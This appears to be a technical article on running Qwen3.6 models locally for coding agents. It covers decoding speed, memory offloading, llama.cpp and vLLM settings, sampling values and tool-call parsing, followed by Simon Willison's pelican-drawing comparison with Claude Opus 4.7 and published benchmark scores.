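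With a gain that small, a little overhead can make MTP slower than ordinary decoding. In the *Qwen3.6 GGUF Smoke Tests*, MTP slowed the 35B-A3B from 89 to 81 tokens per second. Thc1006 measured an 11% loss on two A100 data-centre cards. Thc1006 also tried other forms of speculative decoding on an RTX 3090, including drafting with a separate small model. In the first round of tests, the average speed fell by 3 to 12%. In a follow-up with prompts that kept drafting active throughout, the small model cut the speed by more than half with most settings, even when the main model accepted every draft. Thc1006 blames the additional experts, but the estimate above suggests that they are only part of the problem, since they don't cancel out the gain by themselves.

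MTP can be even less useful when some experts are in main memory. Techyon describes a test on a 16GB RTX 5080 in which MTP slowed a 4-bit 35B-A3B by 23%. The file is too large for the card's memory, so checking several tokens at once means fetching more experts from slower main memory.

In *MTP Speculative Decoding Actually Works on MoE*, the developer njannasch reports that the 35B-A3B reached up to 144 tokens per second with MTP on a 16GB RTX 5060 Ti, with 70% of drafts accepted. *Qwen 3.6 35B on RTX 5060 Ti* gives 98 without MTP. The first figure is a peak, so the usual gain is probably smaller. Code is often predictable, which makes drafts more likely to be accepted. MTP is generally worth using on the 27B if about 1GB of memory is free, but on the 35B-A3B it is worth testing on your own work first.

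### How much faster NVFP4 is

Unsloth advertises its NVFP4 version of the 27B as 2.5 times faster than other NVFP4 files. The comparison used a B200, a data-centre card, handling 128 requests at once. In this test, Unsloth's version generated 6,863 tokens per second in total, and Nvidia's generated 2,403. For a single request, Unsloth's version was only 9% faster (125.9 tokens per second compared with 115.6). For the 35B-A3B, the single-request gain was 23%.

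The large gain depends on running many requests at once. With 128 requests, each weight the card reads serves 128 tokens, so calculation becomes the bottleneck, as in prefill. Unsloth's NVFP4 files let Blackwell cards do these calculations directly in 4-bit numbers. For a person running one agent at home, memory bandwidth mostly limits decoding speed, and an NVFP4 file is no smaller than a typical 4-bit GGUF. The format could still shorten the wait when an agent reads long files, but Unsloth's test doesn't measure that separately.

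### Keeping experts in main memory

A GPU that is too small to hold all of 35B-A3B can still run it at a useful speed. In llama.cpp, `--n-cpu-moe N` keeps the experts of N layers in main memory, where the CPU runs them, and leaves the rest of the model on the GPU. Thomas tested this on an RTX 3090 and used the freed memory for more context.

| Layers with experts in main memory | Context that fits | Prefill | Decoding |
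|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89,600 | 3,360 | 140 |
| 10 | 262,144 | 1,154 | 89 |
| 12 | 262,144 | 1,008 | 85 |

Moving the experts of ten layers to main memory added about 4 milliseconds per token. The processor has to read only the experts that the token uses, about 0.15GB for those ten layers. At 50GB per second, which is typical of desktop memory, this takes 3 milliseconds. If a quarter of the dense 27B were in main memory, the processor would have to read about 4GB for each token, which would take more than 80 milliseconds.

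Prefill speed falls by about two-thirds, and decoding speed by just over a third. A batch of prompt tokens uses almost every expert, so the computer has to either copy all the experts to the GPU or run them on the much slower CPU. The prefill slowdown affects an agent that opens many files more than it affects ordinary chat.

On a 12GB RTX 3060, InsiderLLM got 39.4 tokens per second from the 35B-A3B with some of the experts in main memory. Cards with more memory need fewer experts moved off them. In *RTX 5070 Ti + 9800X3D running Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 79 t/s*, marlang got 79 tokens per second on a 16GB card with a context window of 128,000 tokens. According to marlang, moving all the experts to main memory, as is commonly advised, wastes a lot of speed on such a card. It is better to start with a high number of experts in main memory and lower it until the card is nearly full.

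The dense model runs much more slowly than the mixture-of-experts model when it doesn't fit in VRAM. A Hacker News user with only 6GB of VRAM got about 25 tokens per second from a 35B-A3B model but only 1.7 from Qwen3.5-27B. Even a few layers in main memory may slow the dense model down. In *Qwen3.6:27b Local Evaluation*, the 27B ran at 35 tokens per second entirely on an RTX 3090, but at about 10 with four layers in main memory. Other programs were also using the card during the slower run, so the four layers don't account for the whole difference.

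### Heat, power and battery life

Generating text keeps the GPU busy, and an agent can run for hours, so heat is a practical problem on laptops. Migdał's M5 Max became so hot that he moved it off his knees and photographed it with a thermal camera. The owner of an M4 Max laptop says on Hacker News that they keep it on a stand with a separate keyboard and screen, and that the fans get loud but tolerable.

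Another user there suggests putting a Mac Mini in the basement and connecting to it over the home network. This solves the noise and heat problems, but the Mini is slower. Its quoted memory bandwidth of 273GB/s would limit a 4-bit 27B to about 16 tokens per second without MTP, less than half the limit for the fastest M5 Max.

TerminalBytes recorded the Mac Studio's GPU drawing 64W while it ran Qwen3.8-27B. A second monitoring program showed 291W for the whole system, and TerminalBytes doesn't explain the difference. At 64W, the roughly 100 watt-hour battery in a 16-inch MacBook Pro would last just over an hour and a half, and less once the screen and other parts are included. This is a rough estimate because the laptop's M5 Max is a different chip, but a long agent session on a laptop probably needs a power socket.

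Desktop cards draw more power but finish sooner. The RTX 3090 in thc1006's test was limited to 350W, so it uses at most 0.7 watt-hours per 1,000 tokens with the 35B-A3B, which runs at 139 tokens per second. The 27B runs at 38 tokens per second and would use up to 2.6 watt-hours, because the card has to run almost four times as long.

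## Software and settings for a local coding agent

A local coding agent needs a model file, an inference program that loads the model and serves it locally, and a harness. A wrong setting in any of the three often produces a bad answer instead of an error message, which can make Qwen3.6 look much weaker than it is.

### From file to working agent

Only the harness has access to the user's files and terminal, as a diagram in Hugging Face's *Local Agents with llama.cpp* shows. One step of a coding task works like this:

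1. The harness sends the server the conversation so far, along with a description of each tool, such as one for reading files.
2. The server uses a chat template to turn all of this into a single text, which the model continues.
3. A parser in the server separates the model's output into reasoning, ordinary text and tool calls.
4. The harness runs the tools, adds the results to the conversation and sends everything again.

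The cycle repeats until the model answers without calling a tool.

Most harnesses send requests in OpenAI's format. Claude Code uses Anthropic's, which llama.cpp supports by converting each request internally. To use a local model, the user sets the variable `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` to the local server's address before starting Claude Code.

### Which inference program to use

| Program | Model files | Suited to |
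|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | GGUF | One user on almost any hardware, with close control over memory |
| LM Studio | GGUF, MLX | People who prefer windows and menus to a command line |
| Ollama | GGUF, MLX | A quick start with few decisions |
| MLX | MLX | Apple computers only |
| vLLM | Mostly Hugging Face's standard format, including FP8, AWQ and NVFP4 | Several requests at once, or several graphics cards |

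For one person with one agent, llama.cpp is usually the best choice. It runs on Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple hardware and can keep some of the experts in main memory. Ollama needs less setup. According to Ollama's *Pi*, the command `ollama launch pi` installs Pi, a small open-source harness, and connects it to Ollama.

A Hacker News user says that the MLX versions in Ollama are considerably faster than GGUF files on a Mac. But when Migdał compared MLX with llama.cpp directly on his M5 Max, llama.cpp was slightly faster, generating 93 tokens per second with the 8-bit 35B-A3B compared with 85 in MLX. MLX used much less memory for the 27B (28GB compared with 41GB), partly because llama.cpp reserves the whole KV cache in advance.

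vLLM makes sense at home mainly for people with two cards. *A vLLM Docker Compose recipe for running Qwen 3.6 27B* (2026) splits a 4-bit version across two RTX 3090s, with the full context window, an 8-bit cache and up to two requests at a time. vLLM's own recipe says that a 4-bit version also runs on a single 24GB card, while the 8-bit FP8 version needs 40GB.

### Willison's command, option by option

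Willison ran the 27B with llama-server, the server program in llama.cpp, using settings from the Hacker News user benob. The table explains the main options, with defaults from Debian's *llama-server* manual page of August 2026.

| Option | What it does | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `-hf unsloth/Qwen3.6-27B-GGUF:Q4_K_M` | Downloads the file from Hugging Face, or reuses a saved copy | – |
| `--no-mmproj` | Leaves out the vision file | Vision file included |
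| `-c 65536` | Sets the context window | The model's full window |
| `--fit on` | Adjusts any unset options so that the model fits in memory | On |
| `-np 1` | Handles one conversation at a time | Automatic |
| `--cache-ram 4096` | Limits the main memory used for saved conversations, in MiB | 8,192 |
| `-ctxcp 2` | Limits the number of checkpoints per conversation | 32 |
| `--jinja` | Turns on the chat template engine | On |
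| `--reasoning on` | Turns on thinking mode | Automatic |
| `--chat-template-kwargs` | Passes settings to the template, here `preserve_thinking` | None |

The first thing to set for an agent is `-c`, the size of the context window. If the user doesn't set it, `--fit` may reduce the window to as few as 4,096 tokens on a small card. Willison set it to 65,536 tokens, so `--fit` could only save memory in other ways, such as moving layers off the graphics card.

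`-np 1` gives one agent the entire window, because parallel conversations share it. But a harness may send short side requests, for example to title the session, and these push the main conversation out. The server can save that conversation's KV cache in the memory set by `--cache-ram` and restore it afterwards. At 64KiB per token, 4,096MiB holds about 65,000 tokens, or one full window in Willison's setup.

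Checkpoints matter more for Qwen3.6 than for most models. If a harness changes an earlier part of a conversation, the server can keep the KV cache from before the change, but it can't rewind the DeltaNet state. It therefore saves copies of that state, called checkpoints, and restarts from the latest usable one. Pi's *Local Models with llama.cpp* warns that hybrid Qwen models can't reuse part of a cached prompt without checkpoints.

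Each checkpoint takes about 150MB with the 27B, so the default of 32 can use nearly 5GB. Willison's limit of two saves most of that and is fine for a single drawing. An agent with a long history should have more, since otherwise it may have to reprocess the whole conversation.

### Sampling values

Sampling settings control how randomly the software picks each token. The temperature T divides every token's score z before softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

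pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, lowering it to 0.6 changes them to 97.5% and 2.5%. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to p. Min-p removes tokens that are far less likely than the best one. Qwen's recommendations for the 27B, reproduced by Unsloth, are:

| Setting | Thinking, general | Thinking, precise coding | No thinking |
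|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Top-p | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Top-k | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Min-p | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Presence penalty | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Repetition penalty | 1.0 (off) | 1.0 (off) | 1.0 (off) |

Willison used the coding values. llama.cpp defaults to a temperature of 0.8, a top-k of 40 and a min-p of 0.05, so all the coding values are worth setting explicitly. A harness can override the server's values in its requests.

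The presence penalty makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. Qwen suggests raising it, up to 2, if the model repeats itself endlessly, but warns that high values can make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse. Raising the penalty seems especially risky for code, where a variable needs the same name every time.

These values are less exact than they look. Alibaba Cloud reports using a temperature of 1.0, not 0.6, for its own SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench runs with the 27B. PhilippeEiffel noticed in *Inconsistent parameters recommendation* that the 35B-A3B's card lists two different sets of values for reasoning tasks without thinking. A temperature of 0.6 is a sensible starting point for coding, but 1.0 is probably also reasonable for an agent.

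### Thinking mode and preserve_thinking

Setting `enable_thinking` to false stops the models from reasoning before they answer, but they do not officially support Qwen3's `/think` and `/nothink` commands.

By default, the template keeps only the reasoning written since the user's latest message. If an agent makes 20 tool calls to fix a bug, the reasoning between those calls stays in the context until the agent finishes. When the user then asks for a test, the template removes that reasoning but leaves the tool calls, results and answers. With `preserve_thinking` on, the reasoning stays too, so the model can still use its explanation of why it rejected another solution.

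Alibaba recommends the setting for agents. It can make their decisions more consistent, and it helps the server reuse its cache. Removing old reasoning changes the middle of the conversation, so the server has to go back to a checkpoint and reprocess everything after it. If the reasoning stays, the server only has to process the new message.

Preserving reasoning from earlier requests uses up context. If each request leaves 15,000 tokens of reasoning, five requests fill 75,000 tokens, which is more than Willison's window holds. Qwen says that preserving reasoning often lowers total token use, while Unsloth says it raises it. Neither gives measurements, and both could be right, since the prompts get longer but the model may have less to work out again. The setting seems worthwhile with a window of 128,000 tokens or more, and much less so with 32,000. It makes no difference within a single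 long task, because the template keeps that task's reasoning anyway.

The harness also has to send the reasoning back to the server, or there is nothing to preserve. A developer working on ik_llama.cpp, an offshoot of llama.cpp, writes that harnesses using Anthropic's format reliably send it back, but those using OpenAI's format often drop it. llama.cpp's support for Anthropic's format didn't pass on template settings such as `preserve_thinking`, but a changelog on Hex, a site for software packages, lists a fix. With `--log-prompts-dir`, llama-server can save the prompts it receives, which should help a user check whether the old reasoning is still there.

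### Chat templates and tool calls

A model is trained on conversations in a particular layout, with special markers at the start and end of each message. The chat template reproduces that layout, and a GGUF file includes a copy of the template. If the template puts a tool result in the wrong place, the model gets input in a layout it wasn't trained on and may ignore the result or repeat the call.

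Some harnesses give their instructions the role "developer" instead of "system". Unsloth added support for this role to its versions of Qwen3.6 so that they work in OpenCode and OpenAI's Codex. Tool calls with nested data had sometimes failed, so Unsloth also changed how its files handle them.

A tool call can fail even if the model writes it perfectly, because the parser may not recognize its format. Qwen3.6 writes a tool call as a function name and parameters inside XML-style tags, while some other models use JSON. A user who posted a configuration on Qwen's Hugging Face page for the FP8 version notes that vLLM's `hermes` parser, made for JSON, leaves Qwen3.6's calls as plain text. The harness then finds no call to run, so the agent appears to announce an action and stop.

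In vLLM, the correct options for tool calling are `--enable-auto-tool-choice --tool-call-parser qwen3_coder`, and the option for parsing reasoning is `--reasoning-parser qwen3`. Several of the basic example commands from Qwen and vLLM leave out the tool options, so a server started with one of them can chat but can't run an agent properly.

allanchan339 (2026), in *Qwen 3.6-27B-FP8 on vLLM*, describes a subtler failure. The 27B sometimes started a tool call without first closing its reasoning block, so the call could get lost in the reasoning. The `qwen3_xml` parser had handled this with Qwen3.5-27B but not with Qwen3.6. Switching to `qwen3_coder` and a modified template fixed it, although that template requires `preserve_thinking` to be off.

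llama.cpp chooses its parser automatically. If an agent keeps stopping early, starting the server with `--skip-chat-parsing` returns the model's raw output. A well-formed tool call in that output means the model did its part and the software lost the call.

Such bugs are common just after a release. According to one of its developers on Hacker News, Unsloth uploaded its Gemma 4 files four times, three times because of bugs in llama.cpp and once because Google improved the template. Another user there reasonably advises waiting a week or two before judging a new model. Early complaints about Qwen3.6 may likewise describe faults that no longer exist.

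### Other documented faults

Ollama sets a context window of only about 4,000 tokens on cards with less than 24GB of VRAM, according to a Hacker News user, who says that Claude Code needs at least 64,000 to do anything useful. Another user reports that OpenCode and an agent manager called Paperclip together fill 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. With a 4,000-token window, the model may never get the whole task. Raising the context length in Ollama's settings fixes this. A simpler harness also helps. In a comment quoted by Willison, llama.cpp creator Georgi Gerganov says he uses the 27B in a stripped-down Pi with a short system prompt.

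Version 13.2 of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its GPUs, can make the models produce gibberish. The Unsloth developer attributes this to a fault in Nvidia's compiler, and Unsloth recommends CUDA 13.3 or a version before 13.2. On launch day, a user got gibberish from the UD-IQ4_XS file of the 35B-A3B on CUDA, but not from a larger file or when using Vulkan. This may have been the same fault, but the user didn't give a CUDA version. By June, llama.cpp's *Releases* listed Windows downloads with CUDA 12.4 or 13.3, so the problem now mainly affects people who use older copies or compile llama.cpp themselves.

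WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows, has caused memory failures even on a 96GB card. A user on the FP8 version's page couldn't start the 27B in vLLM or SGLang, a similar program, because the software failed to reserve 3.5GiB although 50GiB was free. After more than eight hours of tests, the user blamed WSL2 and was waiting for llama.cpp to support Qwen3.6, although llama.cpp already supported it.

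Someone else later posted a working vLLM configuration for the same kind of card. It limits vLLM to 80% of the card's memory, because at 90% vLLM kept crashing when the free memory was in pieces too small to use. It also avoids the `expandable_segments` setting, which WSL2 doesn't support.

vLLM can also crash at start-up because it reserves a separate DeltaNet state for each simultaneous request. In one of that user's tests, the default of 1,024 requests was far above the 235 that fit. Someone with one or two agents can simply set `--max-num-seqs 2`.

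### A complete example with OpenCode

This example runs the 27B in OpenCode, an open-source harness, with a context window of 131,072 tokens. It needs about 21GiB, which fits on a 24GB card and only just fits on a 32GB Mac. After installing llama.cpp (`brew install llama.cpp` on a Mac) and OpenCode, the owner starts the server:

```bash
llama-server -hf unsloth/Qwen3.6-27B-GGUF:Q4_K_M \
  --alias qwen3.6-27b --port 8080 --no-mmproj \
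  -np 1 -c 131072 -ctk q8_0 -ctv q8_0 \
  --temp 0.6 --top-k 20 --top-p 0.95 --min-p 0 \
  --chat-template-kwargs '{"preserve_thinking": true}'
```

`-ctk` and `-ctv` store the keys and values in 8 bits. In Windows PowerShell, the last line needs different quotation marks: `"{\"preserve_thinking\": true}"`. Multi-token prediction requires Unsloth's MTP version of the file and two more options, `--spec-type draft-mtp --spec-draft-n-max 2`.

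The next step is to save these settings in `~/.config/opencode/opencode.json`:

```json
{
  "model": "local/qwen3.6-27b",
  "provider": {
    "local": {
      "name": "This computer",
      "npm": "@ai-sdk/openai-compatible",
      "options": { "baseURL": "http://127.0.0.1:8080/v1" },
      "models": {
        "qwen3.6-27b": {
          "name": "Qwen3.6-27B 4-bit",
          "limit": { "context": 131072, "output": 32768 }
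        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The model name matches the `--alias` in the server command, and the context limit matches `-c`. OpenCode uses the limits to calculate how much context remains, so a missing or excessive value can let a session exceed the server's context window. The output limit is 32,768 tokens, which Qwen recommends for most requests. Hugging Face's example for a Gemma model allows only 8,192, which could cut Qwen3.6 off mid-reasoning.

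Running `opencode` in a project folder starts the agent. A good first test is to ask what a particular file contains, because a correct answer requires a working tool call.

Pi can use the same server through an entry in `~/.pi/agent/models.json`. The current Pi package is `@earendil-works/pi-coding-agent`. Older guides, including Hugging Face's and Ollama's, use a package that LLM Gateway's *Pi Coding Agent Integration* lists as deprecated.

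llama.cpp also changes quickly, with about 3,100 updates between April and October 2026, according to the release notes of localLLM, a package built on it. Every option in Willison's April command is still in the August manual, but some older options for speculative decoding are gone. A newer installer provides a single program called `llama`, in which `llama serve` starts the server. Pi expects that server on port 9931, whereas the August manual gives 8080 as the default, so it is safest to set the port explicitly, as the example does.

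## Simon Willison's comparison with Claude Opus 4.7

On 16 April 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. Simon Willison asked both models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle and preferred the one Qwen drew on his laptop. Several websites then reported that a free model on a laptop had beaten one of the strongest commercial models. The comparison consisted of five drawings, and Willison doubted that Qwen was the more useful model.

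### A drawing written as code

Willison always uses the same prompt: "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". In an SVG file, for example, these two lines of code draw a wheel and one bar of a bicycle frame:

```svg
<circle cx="120" cy="260" r="50" fill="none" stroke="black"/>
<line x1="120" y1="260" x2="190" y2="260" stroke="red"/>
```

The first line puts the centre of the wheel 120 units from the left edge and 260 from the top. The second line starts the bar at the same point, so it meets the axle. If the model wrote 150 instead of 120 there, the bar would start among the spokes. A full drawing has many shapes, and in Willison's test the model has to keep their positions consistent without seeing the result.

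*Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models* (Willison, 2026) contrasts this method with image generators such as Midjourney, which output pixels directly. Qwen3.6 and Opus 4.7 only write text, so the pelican prompt tests whether they can describe a picture in code.

### How the pelican became a benchmark

Willison first tried his prompt for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle in October 2024, on 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Willison, 2024, *Pelicans on a bicycle*). He chose it because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure the models had never seen such a drawing. In one early result, the bicycle was two circles joined by a triangle.

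The test was partly a joke about how hard it is to compare models. In a June 2025 talk, *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, Willison counted 30 significant releases in six months and said he found the usual scores and leaderboards increasingly unsatisfying. To his surprise, better models tended to draw better pelicans during the test's first year.

Qwen's drawings improved a lot. In July 2025, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which like Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses about 3 billion parameters per token, produced a jumble of shapes with a pelican that Willison compared to a grey snowman. In February 2026, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 flagship drew a good pelican on a bicycle, though the bicycle's frame was incomplete. Both models ran on servers, so neither had the disadvantage of being compressed to fit a laptop.

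### The five drawings of 16 April

For Qwen, Willison used Unsloth's 20.9GB UD-Q4_K_S file, a 4-bit version of the 35B-A3B, in LM Studio on a MacBook Pro M5. He used Opus 4.7 as a hosted service, and after its first attempt he gave it a second one with thinking set to the maximum. Willison's blog post from that day describes the results:

| Prompt | Model | What Willison noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Pelican on a bicycle | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Correct frame, clouds, a "dorky looking" pouch and a caption on the ground |
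| Pelican on a bicycle | Opus 4.7 | Entirely wrong frame, a sun but no clouds, a pelican looking backwards with a smaller pouch |
| Pelican on a bicycle | Opus 4.7, maximum thinking | Frame wrong in a different way, bolder lines, a slightly better pelican |
| Flamingo on a unicycle | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Spokes too long, sunglasses, a bow tie, what looks like a cigarette, and a caption with hearts |
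| Flamingo on a unicycle | Opus 4.7 | A competent but slightly dull flamingo on a black wheel |

The bicycle frame was the deciding factor in the pelican round. A normal frame is roughly two triangles that share a side, with a fork holding the front wheel, and many people draw it incorrectly from memory.

Qwen's pelican was good enough to make Willison wonder whether Alibaba had trained the model for his test. He used the flamingo prompt, one of several he had kept private, to see whether the model would do much worse on a prompt unlikely to be in its training data. He preferred Qwen's flamingo too, partly because of a comment in its SVG code, "Sunglasses on flamingo!", which doesn't appear in the picture.

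Many readers on Hacker News disagreed with Willison about the flamingo, pointing out that Opus's bird sits on the seat with its feet on the pedals. Qwen's sits on the tyre, has only one visible eye and a leg that doesn't reach the pedal, and wears unrequested sunglasses. Others liked Qwen's drawing for its humour. Qwen had more support on the pelicans, although one reader thought its bird looked like a stork with a bent beak, and another preferred both of Opus's drawings.

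### The 27B and readers' own attempts

Six days later, Willison gave the pelican prompt to the 16.8GB version of Qwen3.6-27B and called the result outstanding for a local model of that size. The bicycle had spokes, a chain and a correctly shaped frame, though the handlebars were slightly detached. The pelican had a wing on the handlebars, and its oddly bent legs reached the pedals.

The same model did less well with "North Virginia opossum on an e-scooter", a prompt a reader had suggested for an earlier model. Willison's caption describes a cat-like creature in a visor riding a futuristic motorcycle through a neon city. The style is impressive, but both the animal and the vehicle are wrong.

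Readers who tried to repeat the 35B-A3B result had mixed success. One ran the same model in LM Studio on an M1 Max laptop and got a picture in under 90 seconds, but mainly compared the scenery and didn't mention whether the bicycle frame was right. Another made three pelicans with an 8-bit version and found them "definitely NOT opus quality". Compression is unlikely to explain the worse pelicans, because an 8-bit file normally stays closer to the original model than Willison's 4-bit file. The drawings probably vary a lot between attempts.

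Juan Torchia also reports a win for Qwen in a post on the developer site DEV Community, but the task was to draw a pelican in ASCII art, a picture made of keyboard characters. This is another case where Qwen did better on an unusual drawing task, but it doesn't reproduce Willison's result.

### How much the drawings can show

Willison generated one pelican drawing with Qwen and two with Opus, and one flamingo drawing with each. He was the only judge, knew which model had made each drawing and set no criteria beforehand. He has since called the benchmark "deeply unscientific". Such a small test can easily produce a misleading winner, because even good models often draw bicycles badly.

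Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, had seven newer models draw eight animals on six vehicles. An AI judge found a missing or disconnected part in two-thirds of the bicycle drawings. If Qwen3.6 and Opus 4.7 were equally good, each drawing a sound bicycle a third of the time, then in about 15% of such comparisons Qwen would succeed on its only try and Opus would fail both of its tries.

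Opus's trouble with bicycle frames may have been more than bad luck. In his September talk, *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison shows that Claude Opus 4.5 had also drawn a badly misshapen frame in November 2025. He names the same model as one of two that made coding agents reliable enough for daily use, so a Claude model could be poor at drawing bicycles and very good at programming.

The skill is narrow even among drawing tasks. Willison wrote on Hacker News that Claude is very good at SVGs and he often uses it to make small icons. The pelican prompt also doesn't test whether a model can keep using tools reliably in a long session. Willison considers this its biggest limitation (*Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*, 2026).

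### Whether Alibaba trained for the pelican

Five months before the comparison, Willison (2025) argued in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* that a lab that trained its models to draw them would get caught, because he would try other animals on other vehicles and a sharp drop in quality would reveal the training. He also noted that even the best models still drew laughably bad pelicans, so any such training wasn't going well. After the flamingo test, he wrote on Hacker News that it had convinced him Alibaba had not cheated.

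One flamingo test is weak evidence for this because the result depends on what the judge values. Qwen won both rounds on style. Judged on whether the rider is on the seat, it won with the familiar pelican prompt but lost with the new flamingo one, which is what training for the pelican would produce. Some readers concluded that Qwen had been trained for it.

A later test supports the same conclusion. In July, Willison said he was looking forward to finding a model that drew a great pelican on a bicycle and a terrible sloth on a skateboard. A reader tried the sloth with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and found the result barely recognizable, while Opus 4.7's was far better. The reader was looking for a failure and described only one drawing from each model, but the prompt came from Willison, so the reader hadn't picked it to make Qwen look bad.

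Castillo's study is much larger, with 1,008 drawings, but it included Qwen3.7-Max instead of Qwen3.6. It estimated how hard each of the 48 combinations was, then checked whether any lab did better than expected on pelicans, bicycles or the two together. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of 48, and no lab had a statistically significant advantage on it. The margins of error averaged about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, so the study could have missed a modest boost. The adjusted comparison also measures each lab against the average of all seven, which would hide any boost they all shared.

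Neither the flamingo test nor Castillo's study can rule out broader training on SVG drawings, which would improve flamingos and pelicans alike. Willison thinks Google may have optimized Gemini for drawing animals on vehicles, since Google's Jeff Dean promoted Gemini 3.1 Pro with a video that included a frog on a penny-farthing and a giraffe in a tiny car. Alibaba also has a reason to work on SVGs, because its own web coding benchmark, QwenWebBench, has an SVG category. Broader SVG training seems a more likely explanation for Qwen's good pelican than training on that one prompt, and it wouldn't be cheating, since people use SVGs for icons and diagrams.

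### What Willison concluded

In the April post, Willison described the benchmark as a joke that had, oddly, tracked how useful models were in general. He wrote that with the new result, "even that loose connection to utility has been broken." He very much doubted that a 21GB compressed model was more powerful or useful than Anthropic's latest release, and recommended Qwen over Opus only for generating an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle.

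Willison still held this view in May, when he wrote in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* that the result mainly showed that the benchmark had passed the limits of its usefulness. He called the models that fit on a laptop "a lot weaker than the frontier" but far better than he had expected. By July he was telling readers not to compare models by their pelican drawings at all, because GLM-5.2, an open model, had drawn better pelicans than Claude Fable 5, which he considered the stronger model.

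Willison still runs the prompt, mainly to check that a new model works, to get a rough idea of how much it reasons, and to compare models from the same family. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B took 21 minutes and used 22,276 reasoning tokens to produce the drawing at its default reasoning setting.

The April result is also out of date as a comparison with the best commercial models. In September, Willison (2026) found in *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* that the drawings from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were much better than those from GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, he wrote that frontier models released in the second half of the year were generally much better at visual design than their predecessors.

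### How others reported it

Willison's headline claimed only that Qwen "drew me a better pelican", but other headlines made the result sound broader. *Benchmark Comparison*, a summary on an aggregator site that lists Willison's username as the author, says Qwen outperformed Opus in an "Image Generation Test", although neither model generated an image directly. In *Local LLM Breakthrough*, Nino described the pelican result as a win in "Visual Reasoning" and a sign of a new era for local models. Visual reasoning usually means answering questions about pictures, and Willison didn't show either model a picture.

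The headline of devtake's *Qwen 3.6-35B-A3B* describes the model as "beating Opus 4.7 on Simon Willison's laptop", but only Qwen ran on the laptop. The article itself is more careful, calling the pelican a single data point and warning readers not to confuse a better choice for a laptop with a better model. It also quotes a sentence, "Qwen likely isn't more powerful overall", that does not appear in Willison's post, though it is close to what he meant.

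## Benchmark scores and the distance to the strongest models

On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of repairing software, Qwen3.6-27B scored 77.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%. On DeepSWE 1.1, a newer test with longer tasks, Qwen3.6-27B solved 13.3% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 59%. Both tests have far more tasks than Willison's pelican comparison and grade them automatically, but Qwen3.6-27B looks close to the strongest models on SWE-bench Verified and far behind them on DeepSWE 1.1.

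### What the three main tests involve

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the agent gets a copy of the project's code and a problem report from GitHub. It has to find and change the relevant code without seeing the tests used to grade the result. The task counts as solved if the code passes the tests for the original fix and still passes the older ones. An experienced developer could make most of these fixes in under an hour.

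SWE-bench Pro works the same way but has larger tasks in several programming languages. A typical solution changes about 100 lines across four files.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks. An agent might have to build an old program from source, recover damaged data or train a small model. Automatic tests check the final state of the machine, so the agent can use any method that works.

### Alibaba's April scores

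The table gives scores in percent. The Qwen scores come from Alibaba Cloud's launch posts, and the Claude Opus 4.5 scores come from Noqta's *Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B Beats a 397B Model on Coding Benchmarks*.

| Test | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.4 | 77.2 | 76.2 | 80.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 49.5 | 53.5 | 50.9 | – |
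| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 51.5 | 59.3 | 52.5 | 59.3 |

The 27B beats its much larger predecessor on all three tests, as Alibaba advertised, but on Verified the lead is one point, or five tasks out of 500. The standard error of a 77% score on 500 tasks is about 1.9 points, so a lead that small could easily be chance. The 27B's leads are more convincing on Terminal-Bench, at 6.8 points, and on SkillsBench, a set of agent tasks that Alibaba ran in OpenCode, where it scored 48.2 against 30.0.

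Noqta lists the larger model's SWE-bench Pro score, 50.9, as its SWE-bench Verified score. This error makes the smaller model's lead on Verified look like 26 points instead of one.

The 35B-A3B's results are more mixed than its launch post suggests. Alibaba Cloud says it beats the older dense Qwen3.5-27B on several key coding benchmarks. It leads by almost ten points on Terminal-Bench but trails slightly on the Verified (73.4 to 75.0), Pro (49.5 to 51.2) and multilingual (67.2 to 69.3) versions of SWE-bench. The newer 27B beats the 35B-A3B on all three tests in the table, so it gives better answers, but much more slowly.

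Other testers have roughly reproduced some of Alibaba's scores on questions with short answers. Alibaba reports GPQA scores of 86.0 for the 35B-A3B and 87.8 for the 27B, both within half a point of Unsloth's 16-bit results. It reports a LiveCodeBench score of 80.4 for the 35B-A3B, about a point below what Li and colleagues measured. The agent scores are harder to check because they also depend on the harness.

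In Alibaba's tests, Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B scored 77.1 on LiveCodeBench, close to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but only 17.4 on SWE-bench Verified. Gemma may be poor at working as an agent, or Alibaba's harness may not suit it. Because Alibaba chose the harness, the comparison is weak evidence that Qwen is four times as good at repairing software.

### What those scores mean for a home computer

For both SWE-bench tests, Alibaba Cloud used its internal harness, with a command line, file-editing tools and a 200,000-token context window. It also corrected some faulty SWE-bench Pro tasks and reran the compared models on the corrected set. This makes the comparison within the table fairer, but the scores aren't directly comparable with other companies' scores on the original tasks.

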